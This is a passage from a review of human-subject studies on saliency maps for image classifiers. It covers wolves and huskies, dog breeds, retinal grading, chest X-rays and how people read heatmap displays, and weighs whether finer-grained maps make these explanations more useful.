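In an appendix, Colin and colleagues suggest that the right amount of detail in a map depends on the size of the features the classifier uses. A plain gradient map breaks a large feature, such as a snowy background, into scattered dots, and people can't tell whether the classifier used the whole area or many small things within it. The leaf classifier seemed to rely on veins and leaf edges, which are too fine for Grad-CAM or a sliding window to pick out.

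The explanation is plausible, but the leaf results are weaker evidence for it than the husky results. The plain gradient beat Grad-CAM on leaves by only 2.2 points, less than half a test image, and the paper's significance tests compare each method only with no maps, not with the other methods. The Grad-CAM group was already at 81.9 per cent after the first five leaves, and it spent the least time on the task, an average of 155 seconds compared with 213 or more for the other methods. This doesn't fit well with the appendix's further suggestion that people needed more time to learn from coarse maps of leaves.

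SmoothGrad and the plain gradient are a closer match, because both score single pixels and SmoothGrad mainly removes speckle. SmoothGrad led by 8.4 points on huskies and 0.2 on leaves, which fits the idea that speckle does harm when the important feature is large. But averaging the gradients also changes what the scores mean, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speckle.

Colin and colleagues tested whether simpler maps were more useful, using each map's file size after JPEG compression as the measure of simplicity. Fine detail usually makes the file larger. In the husky task, methods with simpler maps were clearly more useful, but the leaf results were inconclusive. Each task compared only six methods, so neither pattern is firm. The deletion score didn't predict usefulness in either task, and some of the methods that helped people least had among the best deletion scores.

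### Where, but not what

No type of map helped people predict what the classifier would do on the fox images. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what that evidence was.

For wolves and huskies, the highlighted location is almost enough to predict what the classifier will do, because people can see snow behind one animal and grass behind the other. Both kinds of fox have ears, so when a map highlights the ears, viewers still have to guess whether it matters that they are pointed or round, narrow or broad.

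To test this, Colin and colleagues cut out the patches each method ranked highest and compared those from the two classes using a standard measure of visual similarity. The patches from the two kinds of fox were more alike (scores of 0.378 to 0.41) than those from huskies and wolves (0.241 to 0.309). They suggest that above a certain similarity, maps stop being useful, however faithful or simple they are.

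The result for integrated gradients on leaves doesn't fit such a threshold. The similarity was 0.411, at least as high as for any method on foxes, yet the maps significantly improved people's predictions. Another difference between the tasks is that the husky classifier followed a rule people could learn from a few pictures, while the ResNet-50's mistakes on foxes may not follow any rule that 15 examples could reveal. If the researchers knew how the classifier behaved, they could have checked this by explaining its behaviour in words to one group and seeing whether those people did better.

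A sharper map can show more precisely which pixels a classifier uses, but not necessarily how it uses them. It could narrow the evidence from a fox's whole head to the tip of an ear. Two classifiers could still use the same pixels at the tip, one responding to their colour and the other to the shape they form. Their maps could be identical even if perfectly sharp, yet the classifiers would give different answers for a fox with an unusual coat. An outline in the map might suggest that shape matters, but several methods that draw outlines do so regardless of what the network has learned.

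*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* proposes a way to test for a named property instead. To find out whether stripes matter to "zebra", a user collects pictures of striped things and finds the direction in which they shift the network's internal activations. The method then calculates the share of zebra pictures whose zebra score would rise with a small step in that direction. In the captioned pictures, these results closely matched the evidence about what each network had used. But the experiment with people covered only saliency maps, so it doesn't show that users would understand a network better with this method.

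### Choosing between two vehicle detectors

Developers often have to decide which of two models to deploy. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested whether maps help with this choice. They trained one ResNet-18 to detect trains and buses, and another on pictures of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as trains and buses. Participants studied 32 examples of both networks' predictions, then said which network was more likely to be right on each of 12 new pictures. They also answered three questions about which network to deploy in different situations.

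In another task, participants saw a photograph and a copy of it with a large rectangle blurred, and predicted whether the blur would change the correctly trained network's answer.

The 42 participants whose answers counted all had some experience with machine learning. One group saw no maps. The others saw SmoothGrad maps, Grad-CAM maps or artificial "oracle" maps, either on the examples only or on both the examples and the test pictures. The researchers drew the oracle maps following simple rules to make the answers as obvious as possible. For example, when a network reported a train or bus, the oracle map highlighted a vehicle if there was one.

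Without maps, people were right 67.8 per cent of the time when choosing a network and 56.9 per cent when predicting the effect of blur. These are the percentages for the other groups:

| Maps | Choosing, maps on examples only | Choosing, maps on test pictures too | Blur, maps on examples only | Blur, maps on test pictures too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0 | 48.9 | 65.3 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 58.3 |
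| Oracle | 72.2 | 75.6 | 54.2 | 68.1 |

None of these differs significantly from the result without maps after correction for multiple comparisons, but each group had only five to seven people. When choosing a network, the SmoothGrad group with maps on the test pictures scored 18.9 points below the no-map group, and even that gap just missed significance (p = 0.010, with a corrected threshold of 0.0083). The width of the reported confidence intervals also suggests that the researchers treated every answer as independent, although each person gave 15 answers in this task. The real uncertainty is probably larger than reported, so the experiment can't rule out a useful effect of either kind of map.

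The study by Im and colleagues also gives no reason to prefer coarse or detailed maps. The SmoothGrad group did better than the Grad-CAM group when maps appeared only on the examples, but worse when participants saw maps on the test pictures and chose a network. The two methods also differ in much more than sharpness. Im and colleagues had picked them from a longer list partly because their maps had little noise and few separate highlights, so participants never saw very speckled maps.

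People's written comments are more informative. In the SmoothGrad group that saw maps throughout, one person thought network A treated more pixels as important than B did, while another thought B had more highlights and A's were more focused. They were describing the same two networks, so even a difference in how spread out the maps were did not lead them to the same interpretation.

Maps could also distract people from simple patterns. In the blur task, a picture the network had classified as containing no train or bus kept that classification after blurring. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this pattern, but only three of the 24 people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance, even with so few people.

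The oracle maps had the opposite effect in the other task. Five of the 12 people who saw them noticed that one network mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with one of the six people without maps. Yet their answers were not significantly better. When the oracle maps appeared on the test pictures, they always contained the correct answer, but users can miss it if they don't know how to read the maps.

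### Several explanations for one picture

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) argues that a single map leaves out how the parts of a picture work together. Suppose one classifier recognises a goldfinch if it can see either the head or the wing, and another needs to see both. If the two classifiers give the same score whenever they recognise the bird, RISE would produce the same map for both after rescaling, with the head and wing equally bright. But if only the head were hidden, the first classifier would still recognise the bird and the second would not. A sharper map would not help a user tell the two classifiers apart.

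Their alternative is a structured attention graph. A search divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid and looks for small sets of squares that alone give at least 90 per cent of the network's original confidence. The graph starts with up to three of these sets. Below each one, it shows what remains after removing a single square, along with the network's new confidence. A user can see, for example, that a head is enough, or that removing the beak causes a large drop in confidence.

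Sixty engineering students used either these graphs, Grad-CAM or I-GOS. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, designed I-GOS to find a small, smooth region whose removal lowers the class score as much as possible. If $I$ is the picture, $\tilde I$ a blurred copy and $M$ a mask with values from 0 (blurred) to 1 (visible), it looks for the mask that minimises

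$$f_c\big(I\odot M+\tilde I\odot(1-M)\big)+\lambda_1\lVert 1-M\rVert_1+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M).$$

The middle term keeps the hidden region small. The last term adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, which discourages ragged masks. I-GOS uses integrated gradients to decide how to adjust the mask at each step, and can produce a map at any chosen resolution.

The students saw two versions of a picture with different parts hidden and chose the one that the network would more confidently assign to the original class. They answered ten such questions, first without an explanation and then with one. Their average scores with explanations were:

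| Explanation | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 5.3 |
| I-GOS | 5.4 |
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |

Guessing would give 5, so neither kind of saliency map helped much. Qi and colleagues report that I-GOS does better than other methods on insertion and deletion, but here it gave almost no advantage over Grad-CAM. Because both groups scored so close to guessing, this task can't show whether finer detail would help. Even a larger gap couldn't be attributed to sharpness alone, because the two methods also differ in how they determine what to highlight.

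The graphs used squares as coarse as Grad-CAM's cells, so their large lead didn't come from higher resolution. Part of that lead probably came from the questions, which were about hidden regions, as the graphs were. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the relevant parts of the graph. In a test with 40 more people, Shitole and colleagues found that scores fell significantly when people couldn't click, or when they saw only the graph's starting sets. People still scored higher with the graph without clicking than with either saliency map, though they took longer to read it.

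## Using maps to classify dog breeds, retinal photographs and chest X-rays

In the experiments so far, people mostly tried to predict or judge a network. A doctor reading a scan has to interpret the image correctly, and a saliency map is useful only if it adds information beyond the image itself, the network's advice and what the doctor already knows.

Two experiments tested whether saliency maps help people classify images. One used fairly coarse maps on photographs of everyday objects and dogs, and the other used pixel-level maps on photographs of the retina. Neither gave people both kinds of map for the same task, so any case for or against fine detail must rest on where the maps helped and where they didn't.

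### Accepting or rejecting a label

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed people a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 network had given it, and the network's confidence in that label, then asked them to judge the label right or wrong. The photographs came from ImageNet and from Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds. Before each question, people read a short definition of the label and saw three random training photographs of that class.

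Each person worked with one kind of help throughout:

- the confidence score alone
- the score and a Grad-CAM map
- the score and an Extremal Perturbation map, which comes from a masking method that searches for the small part of the picture giving the class its highest score
- the score and a map from a salient object detector, a separate network that marks the most prominent object and knows nothing about the classifier
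- the score and the three training photographs of the predicted class that most resembled the picture, according to the classifier's own feature maps

The Grad-CAM maps were smooth, and so were the Extremal Perturbation maps, because the researchers blurred the Extremal Perturbation masks by 9 per cent of the picture's shorter side (about 20 pixels out of 224). They also tried plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The main experiment therefore included no pixel-level maps of the classifier.

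After the researchers' attention checks, there were 161 people in the ImageNet experiment and 159 in the dog experiment, all recruited online and without special expertise. A third of the photographs had correct labels and a third had wrong ones. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail, so their labels were wrong too. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

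| Help | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score alone | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Nearest examples | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, no map improved on the confidence score by more than 1.5 points. People shown the nearest examples did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or salient object maps. On dogs, people shown Extremal Perturbation maps or nearest examples did significantly worse than people shown the confidence score alone. People shown Grad-CAM maps did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant, so the evidence that maps did harm in this mix of pictures comes only from Extremal Perturbation.

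All the scores for classifying dog breeds are low. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent. However, participants had no reason to expect so many errors.

### The same help can look good or bad

A real classifier is right much more often than this, so Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the original collections. For comparison, they also added an automatic rule that accepts a label if the confidence score is above a threshold.

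On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.79 per cent of the time, people with only the confidence score 84.79 per cent, and people with maps up to 88.77 per cent, so the maps seemed to help by up to 4 points. At least some of that benefit didn't depend on knowing anything about the classifier, because people with salient object maps also beat the rule by at least about 6 points. Perhaps any highlight on the main object made people look at it more carefully.

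On dogs, people who saw the confidence score or a map scored 76.45 per cent, below the rule's 81.14 per cent. People without maps also scored below the rule, which suggests that participants did worse mainly because they didn't know dog breeds, although Nguyen and colleagues present the result as harm from the maps.

Nearest examples were among the worst kinds of help for dogs in the first analysis but the best in the second, at 82.88 per cent. People with explanations, except those shown salient object maps, tended to accept more labels, which improves accuracy only when most labels are correct. Suppose a trusting person accepts 90 per cent of correct labels and rejects 40 per cent of wrong ones, while a suspicious person accepts 75 per cent and rejects 60 per cent. If 80 per cent of the labels are correct, the trusting person scores 80 per cent and the suspicious one 72. If only a third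 are correct, they score 57 and 65, although neither person's ability to recognise dogs has changed.

### Why maps could hurt on similar breeds

The harm was clearest on adversarial photographs of dogs, where people did best with the confidence score alone and any kind of explanation tended to make them agree with the wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happened because the maps often highlighted a broad region of the dog's body rather than a feature that could identify the breed. The nearest examples had a similar weakness, since they often showed a breed almost identical to the true one.

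In one of the paper's examples, the two breeds are the Bernese mountain dog and the Gordon setter, which are both black with tan markings. A patch of colour over the dog's body shows that the network responded to the dog, which would be true whichever breed it predicted. Someone who takes the patch as a sign that the label is right will accept more labels, both right and wrong. Colin and colleagues found the same limit with foxes, where the map showed the location of the evidence but not what it was.

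A finer map might do better in this case. A Bernese mountain dog usually has a white chest and a white stripe down its face, and a map that highlighted the chest would give viewers something to check against the sample photographs. That would help only if the network really used the chest and viewers made the comparison. The pilot study is a reason for doubt, since the pixel-level maps the researchers tried looked like noise to people.

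For pictures of objects, people could compare the image with its nearest examples. In one case, the network had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, but photographs of real lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. The heatmap for the same picture covered the bird, as heatmaps often did whether the label was right or wrong.

Even people who knew how the methods worked didn't seem to do better with the maps than with nearest examples. In a small follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00 per cent and the six who used nearest examples averaged 76.67. With so few people, and a standard deviation of 8.69 points in the Grad-CAM group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

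### Automatic scores and people's accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people were more accurate on pictures whose maps scored well on three automatic metrics, which all compare the map with a box a person had drawn around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with people's accuracy were 0.22 for overlap, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a pass-or-fail version of overlap. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both ImageNet and dogs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

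Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation between pictures. This is partly because the measure of difficulty was too noisy to correlate strongly with anything. About 30 people per method each answered 30 questions about a pool of 450 pictures, which gives roughly two answers per picture. The analysis also covered only correctly labelled photographs, so it didn't test whether a well-fitting map helps people catch errors. Still, there is no sign here that making a map fit the object more closely would make it much more useful.

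### Grading diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness. Doctors grade photographs of the eye on a five-level scale, from no disease to the proliferative stage, which threatens sight. Early signs include microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels that are easy to overlook. Because these signs are so small, pixel-level detail in a saliency map should be more likely to help with this task than with most others.

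In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. They read each photograph without assistance, with a network's predicted grades, or with both the grades and an integrated gradients map. An earlier abstract of the same study (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) covers nine readers and 1,804 photographs. Three retina specialists determined the correct grades.

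| | Unassisted | Predicted grades | Grades and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grade, eyes with disease (earlier abstract) | 47.5% | 56.9% | 61.5% |
| Moderate or worse disease detected (published study) | 79% | 88% | 89% |

The detection figures come from a summary by the trade publication Ophthalmology 360. On both measures, most of the improvement came from the predicted grades. The map added 4.6 points to accuracy on diseased eyes and only 1 point to detection of moderate or worse disease. The averages for accuracy on diseased eyes each have a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

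Sayres and Krause (2018), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, describe two eyes for which the network's predicted grades alone helped doctors reach the correct diagnosis. For the first, two of three unassisted doctors missed sight-threatening disease, while all three who saw the predicted grades caught it. For the second, the network gave some probability to moderate disease but also gave evidence for a healthy eye. All three doctors who saw these numbers correctly chose "moderate", while two of the three who didn't see them found no disease.

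Expertise also made a difference. According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy*, without assistance general ophthalmologists were 46.3 per cent accurate and retina specialists 62.3 per cent, while the network was 57.9 per cent accurate. With assistance, the general ophthalmologists matched the network, but only the specialists started to exceed it. This suggests that people need some skill of their own to know when to overrule the advice.

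### When the retinal maps helped and when they misled

For most photographs, Taly and colleagues found that the maps added nothing to the predicted grades. They list three exceptions:

- eyes with some disease about which the network was uncertain
- photographs of poor quality
- proliferative disease with features that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment

In all three cases, the doctor had a reason to search the picture again, and the grades alone didn't show where to look. But the laser scars are weak evidence that fine resolution helps. Laser treatment leaves many burns across a wide area of the retina, and a coarse patch over that area might have worked as well. The study didn't test this, because no group saw a coarse map.

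Ophthalmology 360 reports that the maps lowered accuracy on eyes without disease. One plausible reason is that software usually stretches a map's scores over the full range of colours, so even a healthy eye's map has bright spots. A doctor who has learned that bright spots mark lesions may mistake a harmless speck for one. Integrated gradients could add to this problem if it used a black baseline, which tends to give bright pixels higher scores, because a healthy retina also has bright areas.

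The grading errors were probably mild in most cases. The doctors' specificity, the share of patients without moderate or worse disease whom they correctly cleared, remained high in all three conditions. Accuracy could still fall if doctors graded some healthy eyes as "mild", which is an error on the five-level scale but not a false alarm for moderate or worse disease.

Even small losses on healthy eyes matter in screening, where most eyes are healthy. If 80 out of 100 eyes had no disease, a drop of 1.15 points on those eyes would cancel the 4.6 points gained on the other 20. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but missing sight-threatening disease is much worse than diagnosing mild disease in a healthy eye. A clinic might reasonably accept the loss on healthy eyes for the gain on diseased ones, or show the map only when the network predicts disease.

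Assistance also slowed grading. Times fell during the experiment, most sharply with the maps. The doctors may have learned to read the maps faster or to ignore them.

### Finding disease on chest X-rays

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how well maps locate disease, not whether they help anyone diagnose it. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on 668 X-rays to provide the correct answers. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings independently, which gave a human standard for comparison. The researchers scored seven saliency methods on overlap with the correct outline and on the share of hits, as in the pointing game.

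Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network was generally the best combination. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, its overlap was 26.6 per cent lower than the radiologists' on average, and its share of hits was 29.4 per cent lower. The comparison tested only location, since the radiologists knew which findings were present and the researchers counted a map only where the network had detected the finding.

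The gap in overlap varied widely between findings. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2 per cent lower than the radiologists', but for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1 per cent higher. Consolidation often appears as a hazy area without a clear border, so a soft patch isn't much of a disadvantage, and radiologists can easily disagree about where to draw the line. Grad-CAM's hit rate wasn't significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

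With a radiologist, Saporta and colleagues looked through the maps and saw three recurring problems:

- If there were several separate areas of disease, the map often merged them into one.
- The highlighted area was usually much larger than the finding and crossed clear anatomical borders.
- For findings with complicated shapes, the map covered a lot of healthy tissue.

Their regressions support most of this. Overlap was about 0.57 higher for the largest findings than for the smallest, 0.43 lower for the most elongated than for the least, and 0.26 lower for the most irregular than for the most rectangular. (These comparisons assume each feature was scaled from its smallest to its largest value. The preprint also describes a second scaling, but it doesn't fit coefficients this large.) The number of separate areas had no clear effect on Grad-CAM's own scores, but the gap in hits between Grad-CAM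 and the radiologists grew with that number.

Overlap penalizes the same error more heavily when the finding is small. If a map extends 50 pixels too far on every side, the overlap is 0.11 for a square lesion 50 pixels wide and 0.79 for a square heart 800 pixels wide. But the radiologists were scored with the same measure, and the gap between their overlap and Grad-CAM's also depended on the finding's size and shape.

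### How much of this is resolution?

Saporta and colleagues suspect that low resolution is partly to blame, because a Grad-CAM map has only 14 by 14 cells to cover an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell spans about 143 pixels, or roughly 2.5 to 3 centimetres on a standard chest X-ray of about 35 by 43 centimetres. A lung nodule is by definition at most 3 centimetres across, so even a perfectly faithful Grad-CAM map could show little more than its approximate location.

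The benchmark also included three methods that score single pixels: integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, another backpropagation-based method. None did better than Grad-CAM overall. But before measuring overlap, the researchers blurred these maps by averaging each pixel over a square 50 to 100 pixels wide, because the raw maps were too speckled to form regions. The overlap scores therefore compare Grad-CAM's coarse maps with blurred versions of the finer ones. The researchers counted hits on the unblurred maps, but a hit depends only on the highest-scoring pixel, which in a speckled map can be an isolated outlier. The benchmark shows that existing pixel-level methods didn't solve the problem, but it doesn't show that detail is worthless.

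The researchers shrank every X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels before classifying it, so each pixel the network received covers more than a millimetre of the picture. This also limits the saliency maps, because no saliency method can recover detail lost in the shrinking.

Resolution can't explain everything either. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network would rank an X-ray with a device above one without it about 97 per cent of the time, yet the map's highest point lay on the device in only 35.7 per cent of cases. A thin tube is hard to hit with a coarse map, but the network may also have relied on something else, such as signs that the X-ray was taken at the bedside of a very ill patient. In that case the map would be faithful, like one that highlights the snow behind a wolf because the network relies on the snow. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot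 distinguish a network that relies on the wrong part of the image from a map that misrepresents the network.

The maps located disease better when the network was more confident, but the rank correlation over all findings was 0.285, which is too weak for a doctor to rely on in a single case.

### From location to diagnosis

Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes the purpose of such maps as letting doctors see whether the model focuses on the same areas as they do. Accurately locating a finding helps with that, but it improves the diagnosis only if the network is right, the doctor would otherwise have missed or dismissed the finding, and the doctor can recognise it once they look. A sharper outline around a tumour that the radiologist has already identified doesn't improve the diagnosis.

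The X-ray benchmark tested whether maps mark the right location, but not how they affect anyone's diagnosis, and Saporta and colleagues call the effect on users underexplored. The eye study did measure diagnosis, but with only one kind of map, so neither study compares how different maps affect diagnosis. Other tests of location reach conclusions similar to the benchmark's. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* cites work by Arun and colleagues, who applied eight saliency methods to networks for collapsed lungs and pneumonia and concluded that using such maps in medicine needs extra scrutiny.

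Automatic tests of faithfulness don't fill the gap. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* scored maps of chest X-rays by keeping a growing fraction of each picture, in the map's order of importance, and tracking the network's prediction. Guided IG, a pixel-level variant of integrated gradients, scored 0.735 and Grad-CAM 0.594. But keeping random pixels scored 0.683, better than both Grad-CAM and integrated gradients with SmoothGrad (0.639), so Guided IG's lead over Grad-CAM is weak evidence for finer detail. Scattered pixels from all over an X-ray probably give the network a rough view of the whole chest, whereas one restored patch doesn't. The researchers' visual comparison favoured the coarser maps, and they advise caution with the score.

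### Do small lesions need finer maps?

The case for locating features precisely is stronger in medical images than in photographs of dogs or lorikeets. Anyone can find the dog in a picture, so a more precise map doesn't help them find it. A microaneurysm or small lung nodule can take up a tiny part of the image and look much like its surroundings, so a doctor may miss it. A doctor grading diabetic retinopathy also has to judge how many haemorrhages there are and how much of the retina they cover, and a map that merges them into one patch doesn't help with that.

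A map can help a doctor find a lesion even if it is coarser than the lesion. On a grid of 14 by 14 cells, one correctly highlighted cell narrows the search to about half a per cent of the picture, and the doctor can then examine that area in the original image, which is sharper than the map. A finer map would help most where several suspicious structures lie close together, or where the doctor must know which of many small spots the network used. It would help least with large, hazy findings such as consolidation.

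Finer maps also have more places where they can be wrong. A speckled map of a healthy retina highlights many small spots that aren't lesions, and a doctor looking for tiny lesions can't dismiss them for being small. In photographs of everyday objects, people can usually tell that a stray dot on the sky is noise. Fine detail is therefore more useful when lesions are small, but also more harmful when it is false, and the lower accuracy on healthy eyes may be an example of this.

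The problem of scale is greatest in pathology, where a digital slide can contain billions of pixels and the evidence may lie in the shape of a single cell nucleus. The 2026 review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* covers more than 100 studies, with methods ranging from coarse Grad-CAM maps to pixel-level integrated gradients. According to the review, when RISE and similar methods blank out a patch, the result doesn't look like tissue, which distorts the map. Some methods avoid the choice between coarse and fine maps by scoring whole cells, glands or regions of tissue. A pathologist can think about an abnormal gland more easily than about a cluster of bright dots, but the scores depend on how well the software has identified the glands.

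The review also describes a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology. For AI tools that predict how a cancer will behave or respond to treatment, the panel considered sound reference data, accuracy and reliable performance in new settings essential, and recommended explanations but did not require them. The reviewers think explanations help build trust, especially for new tools and high-risk decisions, and advise choosing an explanation method to suit the clinical question instead of looking for one that is best overall.

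## How people read blur, outlines and revealed image regions

Software can display a saliency map's scores by hiding everything below a threshold, drawing outlines or assigning colours, and each choice changes how sharp the same map looks. Several experiments have tested how people read these displays, or whether they can recognise a scene from the highlighted part alone. The results mostly concern plausibility, but they help explain why people may prefer one kind of map without performing better with it.

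### Masks, contours and heatmaps

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps matched an object in a photograph. They divided the participants into three equal groups:

- One group saw masks, which show only the parts of the photograph that score above a threshold.
- Another saw contours, five lines that each join points with the same score, like the height lines on a walking map.
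- The last group saw heatmaps, with colours from dark red for low scores to bright yellow for high ones.

In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of one map, each made with different settings, and picked every version that captured the object. They could also pick none. The instructions were to check whether the highlights covered most of the object, stayed mostly inside it and included its most characteristic parts.

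The researchers measured the true overlap by cutting off each map halfway between its lowest and highest scores, then dividing the shared area by the total area, as Jia and colleagues did. People accepted more versions as overlap increased, and the number rose faster for contours (a slope of 8.53) and heatmaps (7.96) than for masks (4.36). Each slope is the predicted rise in accepted versions if overlap went from 0 to 1. But the researchers deliberately chose imperfect maps, and their selection rules kept overlap below about 0.5, so an increase of 0.1 is more realistic. That would mean about 0.85 more accepted versions with contours, 0.80 with heatmaps and 0.44 with masks.

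Contours and heatmaps did not differ significantly, so five contour lines worked about as well as continuous colour. People's judgements followed the true overlap least closely with masks, even though masks have the hardest edges of the three displays. This is probably because masks hide the difference between strong and weak scores. For one map of a polar bear, one participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another accepted only three of the nine masks. The heatmaps had a dim band across the bear's waist, which the first participant seems to have tolerated, but some of the masks cut the bear in two.

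The heatmap results also show what happens when software makes a map look sharper by raising its contrast. Each heatmap had a lower limit $p_0$ and an upper limit $p_1$, and a score $t$ between them got the colour at position

$$\frac{t-p_0}{p_1-p_0}$$

on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). Scores below $p_0$ got the darkest colour and scores above $p_1$ the brightest. With limits of 0 and 1, scores of 0.45 and 0.7 appear at 0.45 and 0.7 on the scale. With limits of 0.4 and 0.6, they appear at 0.25 and 1, and a soft patch turns into one with a fairly hard edge. Both pairs of limits have a midpoint of 0.5, and Zhao and colleagues found that people responded similarly to heatmaps with similar midpoints, whether the range was wide or narrow. The lower limit, which determines how much of the map stays dark, affected their judgements most. The study used the same colours throughout, so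 it can't show whether a different colour scale would change how people read a map.

### Highlights that spill over or fall short

People tolerated highlights that were too large more than highlights that were too small. On average, they accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map spilled over the object and 2.41 when it covered too little. The researchers counted a map as spilling over if, at the halfway cut-off, it covered at least 75 per cent of the object but at least 75 per cent of the highlight lay outside it. A map covered too little if at least 75 per cent of its highlight lay inside the object but covered at most 25 per cent of it. For maps that spilled over, people accepted 4.24 versions with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks.

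Zhao and colleagues conclude that people accept a poorly fitting map as long as it covers the object. This is plausible, but the nine versions used many different settings, and a higher threshold trims a highlight that spills over. People tended to choose higher thresholds for maps that spilled over and lower ones for maps that covered too little, so some of the versions they accepted may have fitted the object well.

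The number of accepted versions also depends on how much the nine versions differ. If nearly all of a map's scores are either very high or very low, changing the threshold hardly alters the picture, and someone who accepts one version will probably accept most of them. One participant accepted six heatmaps of a bird whose map had this simple pattern. A participant accepted only two for a rose hip whose map had a more complicated pattern. Both maps extended beyond the edges of their objects.

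If a developer wants a map to look right to users, these results favour a threshold that covers the whole object, even if it includes some background. They do not show whether the map should be coarse or fine, because every map came from Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50, which gives a 7 by 7 grid. Resolution does not determine coverage, since a fine map can include a whole dog and some of the grass around it, while a coarse map can cover only the head. Blurred maps do tend to spill over the edges of small objects, so people's tolerance for extra background may make these maps more acceptable to them. Testing the effect of resolution would require coarse and fine maps that covered the same share of each object.

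The researchers also did not ask participants what the network had predicted. They made maps for the network's five most likely labels, so many of the maps explained a label other than the most likely one. Participants may therefore have been right to reject some faithful maps.

### Recognising a scene from a twentieth of the picture

Instead of asking whether a highlight fits, researchers can hide the rest of the picture and test whether people recognise what is left. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder*, did this with 60 pictures of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. They blacked out 95 per cent of each picture. The visible 5 per cent was the part ranked highest by one of four sources:

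- the eye movements of 25 earlier participants
- outlines the same participants had drawn around the part they considered most relevant
- Grad-CAM on a ResNet-152 network
- XRAI on the same network

XRAI computes an integrated gradients score for every pixel. A separate algorithm divides the photograph into segments, and XRAI weights each segment by its pixel scores. If many pixels on the seat of a chair have high scores, the whole seat can rank highly. This turns scattered dots into connected regions that people can read more easily. As with LIME, the crisp outlines come from the photograph, not from the network.

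Participants saw a word such as "desert" for one second, then the visible region, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In the first experiment, with 24 people, the wrong labels came from any of the other five classes. This made some questions easy, because people could tell that a dark square didn't come from a desert without recognising it as a computer screen. In the second experiment, with 24 other people, the wrong label always came from the most similar class, so a picture of a lighthouse might follow the word "windmill". These are the percentages of correct answers and the average response times in the second experiment:

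| Source of the region | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 96.0%, 900 ms | 93.8%, 1,026 ms | 87.1%, 1,014 ms |
| Drawn outlines | 95.8%, 828 ms | 91.0%, 995 ms | 89.6%, 947 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 85.0%, 1,059 ms | 94.0%, 976 ms | 85.0%, 1,002 ms |
| XRAI | 92.5%, 947 ms | 83.8%, 1,292 ms | 80.6%, 1,088 ms |

People were significantly faster and more accurate with XRAI than with Grad-CAM on pictures of lighthouses and windmills, but the reverse was true for rooms. People also did better with Grad-CAM on landscapes, but the difference was significant only in the first experiment. Over all three kinds of picture, accuracy in the second experiment was 88.0 per cent with Grad-CAM and 85.6 per cent with XRAI, which was not a significant difference. These averages do not show that the better method depended on the kind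 of picture.

Müller and colleagues saw likely reasons for the pattern in the revealed regions. Grad-CAM often revealed the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and some of its surroundings, but the part that distinguishes the two is at the top. In rooms, XRAI tended to pick single objects with clear edges, such as table legs, windows and dark computer screens, which could belong to many rooms. Grad-CAM's patches showed more of the surroundings, often including the dishes on a dining table. So a crisp region helped when one object identified the scene, and a loose patch helped when several objects together did, though this rule is tentative because the study had only two classes of each kind. Grad-CAM might have done better with objects that are equally recognisable from any part.

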